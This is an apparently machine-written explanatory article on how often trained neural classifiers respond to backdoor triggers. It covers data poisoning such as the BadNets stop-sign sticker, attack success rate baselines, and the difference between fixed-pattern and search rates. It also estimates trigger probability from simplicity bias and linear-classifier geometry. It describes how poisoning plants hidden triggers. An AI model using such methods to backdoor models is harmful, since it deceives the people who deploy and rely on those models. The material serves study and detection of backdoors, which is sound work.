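# How often trained neural classifiers respond to backdoor triggers, by accident or by poisoning

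## What a backdoor trigger is, and three different rates

A neural classifier has a backdoor if it works normally on ordinary inputs but outputs one particular class whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, is present. Someone can build a backdoor into a model on purpose. Researchers have also found patterns with the same effect on models that nobody tampered with, so how common backdoors are depends on what one counts.

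### How a classifier comes by its behaviour

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function. A large image classifier has millions of weights, and for a given design, the weights and constants determine which label each photograph gets.

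Developers start by drawing each weight at random from a probability distribution (random initialisation), so the untrained network computes an arbitrary function. They also need a training set, which contains inputs with their correct labels, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. To lower the loss by gradient descent, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the starting weights are random, and usually the order of the batches is too, two runs on the same data produce different networks with similar accuracy, so one can speak of the probability that a trained model responds to a trigger. After training, the developers check accuracy on a validation set of examples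 that they kept out of training.

Data poisoning works because gradient descent fits the training labels whether they are right or wrong. To poison a road-sign classifier, an attacker copies some training photographs of stop signs, pastes a small yellow sticker near the bottom of each sign, changes the label to "speed limit", and adds the copies to the training set. The weights that give the lowest loss on this mixture classify plain stop signs correctly and stickered ones as speed-limit signs.

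In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a traffic-sign classifier using a US data set of 8,612 images in three broad classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The poisoned network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network they trained without poisoning. A customer who checked accuracy on the validation set, which contains no stickers, would see a difference of less than one percentage point. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled their photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

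*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) mentions other ways to plant a backdoor: controlling the training procedure, directly changing a finished model's weights, and "clean-label" poisoning, in which every poisoned example keeps its original label. A trigger can be a visible patch, a faint image blended into the whole picture, a change to an image's frequency spectrum, or a pattern that a program computes separately for each input. "Trigger" therefore means a transformation of the input, and pasting on a sticker is the simplest case.

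### Four properties, none of them about history

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor by four properties:

- Functionality: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. A network that labels every sign "speed limit" doesn't qualify, even though any sticker would appear to work on it.
- Exploitability: once someone applies the trigger, the model outputs the target class.
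- Uniformity: one and the same transformation does this for most inputs.
- Stability of human judgement: a person would still classify the altered input as before. The person may notice the sticker, so long as the sign remains plainly a stop sign.

Let $f$ be the classifier, $g$ the transformation, $y_t$ the target class, $L$ the classification loss and $h$ a function that labels inputs as a human would. Functionality requires the average of $L(f(x), y)$ to be small over ordinary inputs $x$ with true labels $y$. Exploitability and uniformity together require the average of $L(f(g(x)), y_t)$ to be small, and stability requires the average of $L(h(g(x)), h(x))$ to be small. Whoever uses the definition has to choose a threshold for each "small". The inputs can come from all classes, which Tao and colleagues call a universal attack, or from one victim class, as with a sticker that only has to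 work on stop signs.

Nobody can compute $h$, so Tao and colleagues limit the size of the change instead. They measure size by the number of altered pixels for a patch, the largest change to any pixel for a blended image, and a distance between style statistics for a colour filter. These limits sometimes allow large changes. One of their trigger families, the composite trigger, covers half of the picture with material from another image. They note that this very likely flips the classification, but a person might also hesitate over how to label such a picture.

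The four properties describe behaviour but not how it arose. Tao and colleagues compare this with software, where an attacker can plant a vulnerability or a programmer can leave one by mistake. An *inserted trigger* works because someone tampered with the data, the training or the weights. An *accidental trigger* works on a model that nobody tampered with; the literature also calls these natural or inherent backdoors. A *clean model* is one that was trained without tampering. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which deals with models that process program code, calls a model normally trained only if its data contains no poisoned samples and its training process is standard and free of malicious manipulation. A clean model can still have accidental triggers, since "clean" describes only how it was trained.

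A backdoor can also be inserted without hostile intent. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) insert backdoors to mark ownership. The owner trains the model to give deliberately wrong labels on a secret set of inputs, and can later use those labels to show where a copied model came from. Their definition is looser than the one above, because the secret inputs can be any list and need not share a transformation.

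### Adversarial examples and their universal cousins

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, calculated for that particular input, that makes a model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. An ordinary adversarial example does not meet the uniformity condition, because the pixel changes that make a model classify one photograph of a stop sign as a "speed limit" sign generally have little effect on another photograph, which needs a new calculation.

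*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports an intermediate case, in which black and white stickers were computed to fool standard road-sign classifiers and put on a real stop sign. The stickers produced the intended wrong class in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This is like the running example, except that nobody had tampered with the classifiers. However, the stickers were tested on many views of one object, not on many different inputs.

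Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$, no larger than a limit $\xi$, that changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of images when added to every image. Any change of label counts, so a universal perturbation in this sense has no target class, which is its main difference from a trigger. Tao and colleagues add that such perturbations limit only the largest change to any pixel. This overstates the difference, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also report results with a limit on the overall size of the change. The lack of a target also matters less than it seems to, because on one network the altered images mostly ended up in a few dominant classes, although the search had aimed at none.

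Adding a target class removes almost all of the remaining difference. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a patch that can be printed, placed in any scene and photographed. When their "toaster" patch was on the table, the classifier output "toaster" with 99% confidence. If such a patch works on most inputs of a clean model, it has all four properties and is therefore an accidental trigger, although the term "adversarial patch" is older.

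### Attack success rate and its floor

The usual measure of a trigger is the attack success rate (ASR). *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines it as the fraction of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is applied. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) also removes the target class from the test set before measuring, to avoid errors.

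Even a pattern with no effect has an attack success rate (ASR) above zero, because the model already puts some inputs in the target class. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of speed-limit signs and 900 of other signs. A clean model labels 97 of the 100 correctly and mislabels 27 of the 900 as speed-limit signs. A sticker that has no effect on the model would then have an ASR of 27/900, or 3%. If the tester forgets to remove the real speed-limit signs, the figure becomes 124/1,000, or 12.4%. Both figures are baselines, so neither is evidence of a trigger. If the model labels 846 of the 900 as speed-limit signs when a second sticker is added, that sticker's ASR is 94%, including the 3 percentage points present without it.

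The floor can be much higher than 3%. *WeDef* (2022) derives it for an untampered classifier with two classes. Every error on the other class is a prediction of the target class, so ASR equals one minus accuracy, and a model that is 80% accurate starts at 20%. The floor also depends on which inputs are counted. Tao and colleagues divide by the whole test set, including the target class, which puts the floor near 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes. If the trigger doesn't change how the model classifies images of the target class, an ASR of 75% on their count corresponds to about 72% when those images are excluded.

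Some patterns lower a classifier's accuracy without being triggers. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs and ran their clean network, accuracy on stop signs fell from 87.8% to 81.3%. The clean network can therefore have classified at most 18.7% of those signs as speed-limit signs, compared with 90.3% for the poisoned network. Because the sticker itself causes errors, the baseline should be how often the clean model predicts the target class on stickered inputs. The rate on plain inputs may be too low. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures ASR on the backdoored model and on a matching clean model with the same triggered inputs, and takes the difference as the backdoor's effect.

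For text, correcting the attack success rate (ASR) for errors that the trigger does not cause can make a large difference. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) distinguishes ASR from ASRD, which excludes those errors. In one attack that rewrites sentences in another style, 21.1% of the altered test sentences were so unlike the training data that a model could well misclassify them anyway. In other cases the rewritten sentence fit the target label, so the model's output was correct and the attack had failed to preserve the label a human would give.

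### The three rates

An auditor who finds a sticker that makes a road-sign classifier misread signs will want to know how surprising that is, but "the base rate of backdoors" can refer to three different probabilities.

The *fixed-pattern rate* is the probability that one pattern, chosen before anyone examines the model, works as a trigger on a clean model. For example, the pattern could be a particular yellow square with "speed limit" as its target. The *search rate* is the probability that at least one pattern in a stated family, such as all stickers of that size, works as a trigger. *Prevalence* is the share of models from a given source that carry an inserted trigger. It depends on how many people tamper with models, so experiments on honestly trained networks cannot measure it.

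For a random clean model $f$, a pattern $t$, a family $T$ and an ASR threshold $\theta$, the fixed-pattern rate is $P(\mathrm{ASR}_f(t) \ge \theta)$ and the search rate is $P(\max_{t \in T} \mathrm{ASR}_f(t) \ge \theta)$. The search rate is at least as high as the fixed-pattern rate of every pattern in $T$, and can be much higher.

In another invented case, the family consists of all square stickers with eight by eight black or white cells, of which there are $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. If exactly one sticker in a million works on every clean model, and which ones work differs at random from model to model, a sticker named in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of working on a given model. Yet every model has about 18 trillion working stickers, so the search rate is 1. If instead one model in a million responds to all the stickers and the rest respond to none, the fixed-pattern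 rate is the same, but the search rate is one in a million. The search rate therefore can't be inferred from the fixed-pattern rate and has to be measured by searching. Even then, a failed search proves little, because the search program may have missed a trigger that exists.

Published work does confuse the two. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, applied the trigger patterns from their poisoning experiments to clean models and got an ASR close to chance: about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on a version with 100 classes, and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. They took this to confirm that the clean models have "no inherent backdoor region", but they had measured a low fixed-pattern rate. One of their clean models was a ResNet-18, a common network design, trained for CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a patch on a different clean ResNet-18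 for the same data, and found one with an ASR of 94.99%.

Confusing the search rate with prevalence leads to false accusations. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, lists as a primary concern that a detector will mistake natural vulnerabilities in a clean model for signs of an attack. Bayes' rule determines how much a detector's alarm should raise the suspicion of tampering, and prevalence is one of its inputs.

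A search rate can also be interpreted only alongside the trigger family, the size limit and the ASR threshold. Tao and colleagues searched 20 downloaded clean CIFAR-10 models. With patch triggers, the search rate was 100% at an ASR threshold of 75%, 55% at 90%, and 15% at 95%. With WaNet triggers, which warp the image slightly, it was zero even at a threshold of 50%. These figures use the best result over several target classes, so an auditor interested in only one class, such as "speed limit", should expect lower rates.

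Whether a patch counts as a trigger can depend on the size limit alone. On an ImageNet model with very strong adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs), the optimiser still produced a patch, but Tao and colleagues did not count it because it was much larger than their limit. Their total of 315 accidental triggers in 54 downloaded models also depends on choices of this kind.

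## What random initialisation says about triggers

A clean model starts with randomly drawn weights and is then trained. The random draw is easier to analyse than the training, because researchers can calculate or count which functions untrained networks compute. This gives a first estimate of how often a rule such as "if there is a yellow square, output speed limit" arises by chance, although a careless calculation can be too high or too low by tens of orders of magnitude.

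### From weights to functions

For a given network design, each setting of the weights produces one function from inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Different settings can produce the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. Drawing weights at random amounts to drawing a function at random, and the *prior over functions*, $P(f)$, is the probability of drawing the function $f$. The probability that an untrained network responds to a pattern is the sum of $P(f)$ over all the functions that respond to it.

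The network used to measure the prior was small enough for the same function to turn up more than once. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and a single output of 0 or 1. The neurons used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Seven binary inputs allow 128 input strings, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, each 0 or 1, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If all were equally likely, ten billion sampled networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

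Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million networks from each of several weight distributions, and ten billion from one. Some functions appeared repeatedly, and the choice of distribution made very little difference. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probability at rank $r$ was close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$. This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about $3 \times 10^{-41}$, a range they report as 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of ten billion can cover only about ten of those orders, so the rest is extrapolated to functions that never appeared in the sample.

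The frequent functions were all simple. The main measure of simplicity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is the number of distinct blocks a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the 128 outputs, read as one string. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability. Researchers call this tendency of random weights to produce simple functions *simplicity bias*.

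Nobody can count functions on photographs this way. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked at how a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under 250 random weight settings. They estimated the probability of each labelling with an approximation for wide networks. Labellings that rarely changed between similar images were more probable, which suggests that the bias also exists in more realistic networks.

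### An upper bound on the prior

The theory behind this result applies to more than neural networks. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied maps from RNA sequences to folded shapes and from parameters to solutions of differential equations, among others. They derived an upper bound on how often random inputs produce a given output. For a network, the random input is the weight setting and the output is the function $f$:

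$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) - b}$$

The Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $f$. No general method can compute it, so $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate, usually from a compression algorithm. The constants $a > 0$ and $b$ depend on the network design and the complexity measure, but not on $f$. As a rule of thumb, $a$ is the number of bits needed to give each possible function a distinct label, divided by the largest $\tilde K$ among those functions, and $b$ is about zero.

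The bound comes from a coding argument. Someone who knows the map can try every weight setting, list every function with its probability, and use a standard code to give likelier functions shorter code words, with about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits for $f$. The code word and a description of the map together specify $f$, so the shortest program for $f$ can't be much longer than the two combined. A function with a high probability must therefore have a short description.

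For this to work, the map must be easy to describe, have many more inputs than outputs, and be nonlinear. Dingle and colleagues also tried a map built from a random 32 by 32 matrix, which takes many bits to write down. Some of its outputs were far more probable than others, but the probable ones were not especially simple. A network's map meets all three conditions. It is easy to describe because a short program can read in a list of weights and evaluate the network.

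The bound does not show that random networks often contain a short rule such as "if there is a yellow square, output speed limit", because it only rules out high probabilities for complicated functions. The bound would hold even if random networks computed all functions equally often, because it falls to about one divided by the number of functions for the most complex functions and is higher for simpler ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the argument doesn't prove that a map is biased, only what the bias must look like if there is one.

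Some simple functions are far less likely than the bound allows. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, can be written in one line of code. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that wide random ReLU networks usually give the same label to inputs that differ in only a few bits. Flipping any one bit changes the output of parity, so its probability is exponentially small in the length of the input. A classifier with a trigger is a milder case, because altering a few pixels changes its label for most inputs. The trigger rule may therefore be less likely than its short description suggests.

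Most random draws land fairly close to the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains why: outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and most inputs are complex, so these outputs have little total probability. An auditor still can't tell from this whether functions with triggers are typical draws.

### Network designs with and without the bias

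Simplicity bias also depends on the design of the network. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting function by its average frequency when written as a sum of waves, its average order when written as a sum of polynomials, and its compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

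Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth, width or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine functions in place of ReLU, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity for all of these, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Teney and colleagues also built a network without any preference for low frequencies. Its outputs looked like white noise, and although gradient descent can train it, they found it useless in practice.

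Most of these experiments used small networks, many with only two inputs. To test a larger network, the researchers sampled 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, drawing new weights each time. The sequences were fairly compressible, and replacing the activation function changed their complexity much as it had in the small networks. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also lists transformers among the designs with simplicity bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which making networks more "chaotic", so that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, weakened the bias and made trained networks generalise worse. Common image classifiers such as ResNet-18 have both ReLU and residual connections, so they probably have a strong simplicity bias.

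A preference for simple functions can make a network rely on the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits next to a band of uniform colour, both of which predicted the label. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour, while those with a moderate preference did best at reading the digit. A colour band that outweighs the digit works much like a trigger, though here the experimenters had put the link between colour and label into the training data.

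### The price of a trigger in bits

The following illustration estimates how much a trigger adds to the description of a classifier. Take images of 28 by 28 pixels, ten classes, and triggers that are black-and-white patches of 3 by 3 pixels. There are $2^9 = 512$ such patches, and each fits in $26 \times 26 = 676$ positions. With ten possible targets, this gives 3,461,120 combinations of patch, position and target. Naming one of them takes $\log_2 3{,}461{,}120$ bits, or about 21.7:

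- 9 bits for the pixels of the patch
- 9.4 bits for its position
- 3.3 bits for the target class

The classifier also needs an "if this pattern, then this class" rule, which takes a further $c$ bits to describe. If the classifiers with and without the rule both lie on the bound, with $a = 1$, then a classifier with one named trigger is $2^{c + 21.7}$ times less probable than the same classifier without it. If $c$ is 10, that factor is about 3.5 billion.

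An auditor searching for triggers would accept any of the 3,461,120 combinations. Adding up their probabilities multiplies the result by $2^{21.7}$, which cancels the 21.7 bits needed to specify one and leaves $2^{-c}$, or about one in a thousand if $c$ is 10. In general, each pattern in a larger family takes more bits to specify, but the family also contains more patterns, so the chance that the network has a trigger need not be small even when each possible trigger is unlikely.

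The cancellation is exact only if $a = 1$. If $a$ were larger, the penalty for naming a pattern would outweigh the number of patterns. There is some evidence that the two balance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the bias towards simple functions exactly counteracts the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises. However, they studied functions in general, and the same balance may not hold for functions with triggers.

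The sum also counts a network once for every trigger it has, so if triggers are concentrated in a few networks, the search rate is lower than the sum. But for each trigger, the calculation covers only one function, the original classifier with the rule added and nothing else changed. Many other functions respond to the same patch, and all contribute to the fixed-pattern rate.

The theory doesn't determine $c$. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and changing the language can shift it by a constant. The theory omits this constant because it is small compared with the complexity of very complicated outputs, but it could easily be larger than the 10 or 20 bits needed for a rule. The bit count is therefore useful for comparing one named trigger with a whole family of triggers, but it doesn't give an absolute rate.

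The bias of random networks towards simple functions also helps to explain why a trigger is easier to insert than the same number of random errors. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images have wrong labels, chosen at random among the other nine classes. Identifying those images takes about 4,000 bits, and listing their labels takes about 1,600 more. If all 500 images carry the same patch and the same wrong label, one rule of $c + 21.7$ bits accounts for them. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that as they randomised more of the labels in training sets of 10,000 images, the probability that a random network would produce those labels fell by many orders of magnitude.

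A difference of 22 bits is far too small to detect in the probability of a whole network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the local volume of Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Local volume is the probability that random weights land in the region around the trained ones where the model behaves almost identically. Their simplest estimator is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and they do not know how close the improved one comes to the truth. The 22 bits needed to name a patch amount to only six or seven orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help to detect backdoors. So far they have compared ordinary networks with "poisoned" ones, which have a smaller local volume, but these were trained to do badly on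 a held-out set of images, with no trigger involved.

### One hundred triggered inputs at once

Suppose a classifier has two classes and outputs the target class when its score is positive, which happens half the time with random weights. For a trigger to work on $m$ inputs, all $m$ scores have to be positive. The same weights produce all the scores, so the scores are not independent, and we can't find the probability by multiplying the individual probabilities. That would give $2^{-m}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for 100 inputs.

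The perceptron, the simplest neural network, shows how wrong this can be. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) considered perceptrons with $n$ binary inputs and random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. They proved that the number of input strings with output 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $2^n - 1$. The proof holds the sizes of the weights constant and varies their signs. There are $2^n$ equally likely ways to choose the signs, and each gives a different number of input strings with output 1.

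With seven inputs, the perceptron outputs 0 for all 128 strings when all seven weights are negative, which has probability 1/128. If each output were an independent coin toss, the probability would be $2^{-128}$. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks without bias terms, adding ReLU layers makes the outputs more lopsided. In their simulations of deep networks, the probability of each constant function (all 0s or all 1s) approached one half.

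A similar calculation is possible for deep networks in the Gaussian-process limit, where the layers are very wide. Each score is then a sum of many small random contributions, so the scores for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Real networks have finite width, but Valle Pérez and colleagues found that this approximation agreed very well with how often ten million random networks, each with two hidden layers of 784 neurons, produced each labelling of ten handwritten digits.

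Suppose that the scores of the $m$ triggered inputs have mean zero and equal variance, and that each pair has correlation 1/2. One can write the score of input $i$ as

$$y_i = \frac{z_i - z_0}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_m$ are independent standard normal numbers. Every pair of scores shares $z_0$, which gives the correlation of 1/2. All the scores are positive exactly when $z_0$ is the smallest of the $m + 1$ numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is $1/(m+1)$. For 100 inputs it is 1/101, compared with $8 \times 10^{-31}$ under independence. The perceptron gives the same formula: it has $m = 2^n - 1$ inputs other than the all-zero string, and they all fall on the negative side with probability $2^{-n} = 1/(m+1)$.

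A correlation of 1/2 isn't extreme. De Palma and colleagues show that when inputs have the same overall size, a random ReLU network's scores are at least as strongly correlated as the inputs. The higher the correlation, the more likely it is that all the scores are positive, up to a probability of one half.

Most untrained networks that give all 100 stickered photographs a positive score output "speed limit" for nearly everything. If a plain photograph's score is as correlated with the stickered photographs' scores as those are with each other, such a network also gives it a positive score with probability 101/102. A backdoored classifier must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and most of these networks are not, so it would be wrong to conclude that one untrained network in a hundred has a backdoor. One has to restrict the count to accurate networks before asking how often they respond to the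 trigger.

Suppose 100 plain photographs of other signs must get negative scores and 100 stickered ones positive scores, with correlation 1/2 between every pair. In the formula above, $z_0$ must be larger than one particular set of 100 numbers and smaller than the other 100. The probability of this is $1/\left(201\binom{200}{100}\right)$, or about $5.5 \times 10^{-62}$. Among networks that classify the plain photographs correctly, the trigger works with probability $5.5 \times 10^{-60}$, far below the naive estimate of $2^{-100}$.

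This second answer is too low. All the stickered photographs contain the same pixels in the same place, and the network can respond to those pixels. The calculation assumes instead that a stickered photograph has no more in common with another stickered photograph than with a plain one, so the network could separate the two groups only by coincidence.

### An additive model of a trigger

The simplest model that includes a shared pattern, again invented for illustration, adds two terms:

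$$\text{score} = g(\text{input}) + h(\text{pattern})$$

The score is the target class's score minus that of its strongest rival, so the classifier outputs the target class when this difference is positive. Without a pattern, $h$ is zero. Training on plain photographs determines $g$ and makes it negative for signs of other classes. The margin is how far $g$ is below zero. No training photograph contains the pattern, so $h$ keeps the distribution it had at initialisation. Suppose this distribution is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$.

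If every photograph has a margin of $3s$, a pattern works when $h$ is greater than $3s$, which has probability 0.00135. It then works on every photograph, because they all receive the same addition, so the probability doesn't depend on the number of test inputs. If the margins vary, the attack success rate is the share of photographs whose margin is smaller than $h$.

With 10,000 patterns that have independent values of $h$, about 13.5 should work, and the chance that none does is about one in a million. The fixed-pattern rate is roughly 0.1%, while the search rate is almost 1. Both depend strongly on the margin:

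| Margin | Fixed-pattern rate | Expected number of working patterns in 10,000 | Search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2s$ | 0.023 | 228 | almost 1 |
| $3s$ | 0.00135 | 13.5 | 0.999999 |
| $4s$ | 0.000032 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| $5s$ | 0.00000029 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

The row for $3s$ resembles experimental results on clean ResNet-18 networks. Patterns that Abad and colleagues chose in advance had no effect, but Tao and colleagues found a working patch by optimisation. This is weak support for the model, since any model with rare but numerous triggers would match these results.

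This result depends mostly on the additive form, in which a pattern has the same effect on every input. If only half the variance of a pattern's effect were common to all inputs, and the other half differed from one input to the next, with the total spread still $s$, the common part would have to exceed about $3.9s$ to carry 90% of inputs across a margin of $3s$. That is 5.5 of its own standard deviations. The fixed-pattern rate would drop from 0.00135 to about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$, and the expected number of working patterns in 10,000 from 13.5 to 0.00017. A network that scores each region of a picture separately and adds up the results would be close to additive, but one whose response to a patch depends on the patch's surroundings would not.

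The ratio of margin to spread matters just as much, and it depends on the size of the pattern. In a one-layer network with random weights and pixels of similar strength, a patch contributes to the variance of the score in proportion to its area. A 3 by 3 patch covers 9 of 784 pixels, so its $s$ is about 11% of the score's standard deviation. If the margin equals that standard deviation, it is about $9.3s$, and a random patch works with probability around $5 \times 10^{-21}$. For a pattern covering a quarter of the picture, the same margin is $2s$, and the probability is 2.3%.

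The model also assumes that the training data contain nothing like the pattern. If some training photographs show yellow squares, or a yellow car behind a stop sign, their correct labels push the pattern's effect towards zero. An unusual pattern is therefore more likely than a common one to keep its initial spread, provided that gradient descent itself does not change $h$.

Finally, the search rate depends on the patterns being independent. Patches that differ by one pixel, or sit one pixel apart, have similar effects on the score, so 10,000 of them may amount to only a few hundred independent tries. At the extreme, if all 10,000 have the same $h$, the expected number of working patterns is still 13.5, but either all of them work or none do, so the search rate is 0.00135.

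## Patterns drawn at random and patterns found by search

In the additive model, the spread $s$ describes the effect of a pattern chosen without knowledge of the weights. Someone who knows the weights can choose a pattern whose effect is many times $s$. Both effects can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, and random deep networks behave in much the same way.

### A linear classifier

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers. If they are scaled so that a typical one has size 1, the picture $x$ has a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) of $\|x\| = \sqrt{d}$, or about 55.4. As in the perceptron, the score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and its sign determines the class. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$.

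The score is a sum of independent normal terms with total variance $\|x\|^2/d = 1$, so it has a standard normal distribution. The squared weights add up to about 1, so $\|w\| \approx 1$. Adding a pattern $p$ changes the score by $w \cdot p$. Among all patterns of norm $r$, those that point along $w$ or directly against it change the score most, by $r\|w\| \approx r$. The smallest pattern that brings the score to zero therefore has norm

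$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} \approx |f(x)|,$$

which is the distance from $x$ to the boundary between the classes. Its median is 0.67, and it is below 2 in about 95% of random draws. A pattern of norm 1, spread over the whole picture, changes a typical number by 1/55, or 1.8%.

Now suppose that someone picks a direction without looking at the weights. Let $v$ be a pattern of norm 1 at right angles to $x$. Then $w \cdot v$ is normal with variance $1/d$ and independent of the score. Moving along $v$, forwards or backwards depending on which brings the score closer to zero, one reaches the boundary at distance

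$$\frac{|f(x)|}{|w \cdot v|} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{|Z_1|}{|Z_2|},$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal numbers. Their ratio is as likely to be above 1 as below it, so the median distance is $\sqrt{d}$. A typical random pattern must be as large as the picture itself, while an aimed one needs a norm of order 1, a gap of about 55-fold.

The probability that adding $r v$ changes the class of $x$ is

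$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For $r = 1$, a random pattern succeeds 0.6% of the time, whereas an aimed pattern of the same norm succeeds 68% of the time. Even a random pattern as large as the picture succeeds only 25% of the time.

The gap also appears when the weights are not random, because choosing the direction at random is enough to produce it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for any linear classifier on $d$-dimensional inputs, trained or not, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly, and found that it accurately predicted the behaviour of trained image networks.

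### One pattern for many inputs

So far the pattern has only had to work on one picture, but a trigger has to work on most of them. In the linear case a single pattern can do this, because the best direction is $w$ for every picture. Adding $2w$ raises every score by about 2. If the negative scores follow the lower half of a standard normal distribution, 95% of them become positive. The pattern also has a target, since it always pushes scores towards the positive class. Only the accuracy condition is not met, because the classifier is untrained.

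In a ReLU network, the direction that raises the score fastest depends on the input. If the network has one hidden layer of $k$ neurons, where neuron $\ell$ has input weights $w_\ell$ and an output weight $a_\ell$ of $+1$ or $-1$, this direction is the gradient, which is proportional to the sum of $a_\ell w_\ell$ over the active neurons. About half the neurons are active for any given input, and another input activates a different half.

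Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) remark in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that a step along the sum over all neurons, active or not, would also produce them. This direction does not depend on the input, so it gives a universal perturbation. In a wide network with their scaling, the score rises by about $1/\sqrt{2}$ per unit of norm along an input's own gradient and by about $1/2$ along the shared direction. The shared pattern therefore needs to be only about 41% larger for the same effect.

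### Restricting the search to a patch

A sticker can change only the pixels it covers. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only a random $m$-dimensional subspace. They found that changing a linear classifier's output then takes a perturbation with a norm about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the shortest distance to the decision boundary, or about ten times if $m$ is 1% of $d$. The same rule holds for a patch covering $m$ input values if the classifier's weights are independent and normally distributed.

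The limited range of pixel values can also prevent an attack that changes only a few pixels. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a linear classifier on $d$ inputs, with weights no larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$ and a score of at least 1. To flip its decision by changing only a few inputs, an attacker has to change at least one of them by an amount of order $\sqrt{d}$, far outside the range of a real picture. Daniely and Schacham use this example to question an earlier theorem that changing a few inputs is enough, because the theorem put no limit on the size of each change.

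This example shows how large a patch must be if its values stay between $-1$ and $+1$. Assume every photograph has a score of $-1$ and its numbers are independently $+1$ or $-1$. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels replaces 108 of the 3,072 numbers. An aimed patch gives each number the same sign as its weight, which raises the score by about $0.8 \times 108/55.4 \approx 1.56$. The contributions of the covered pixels vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the patch works on more than 99% of photographs.

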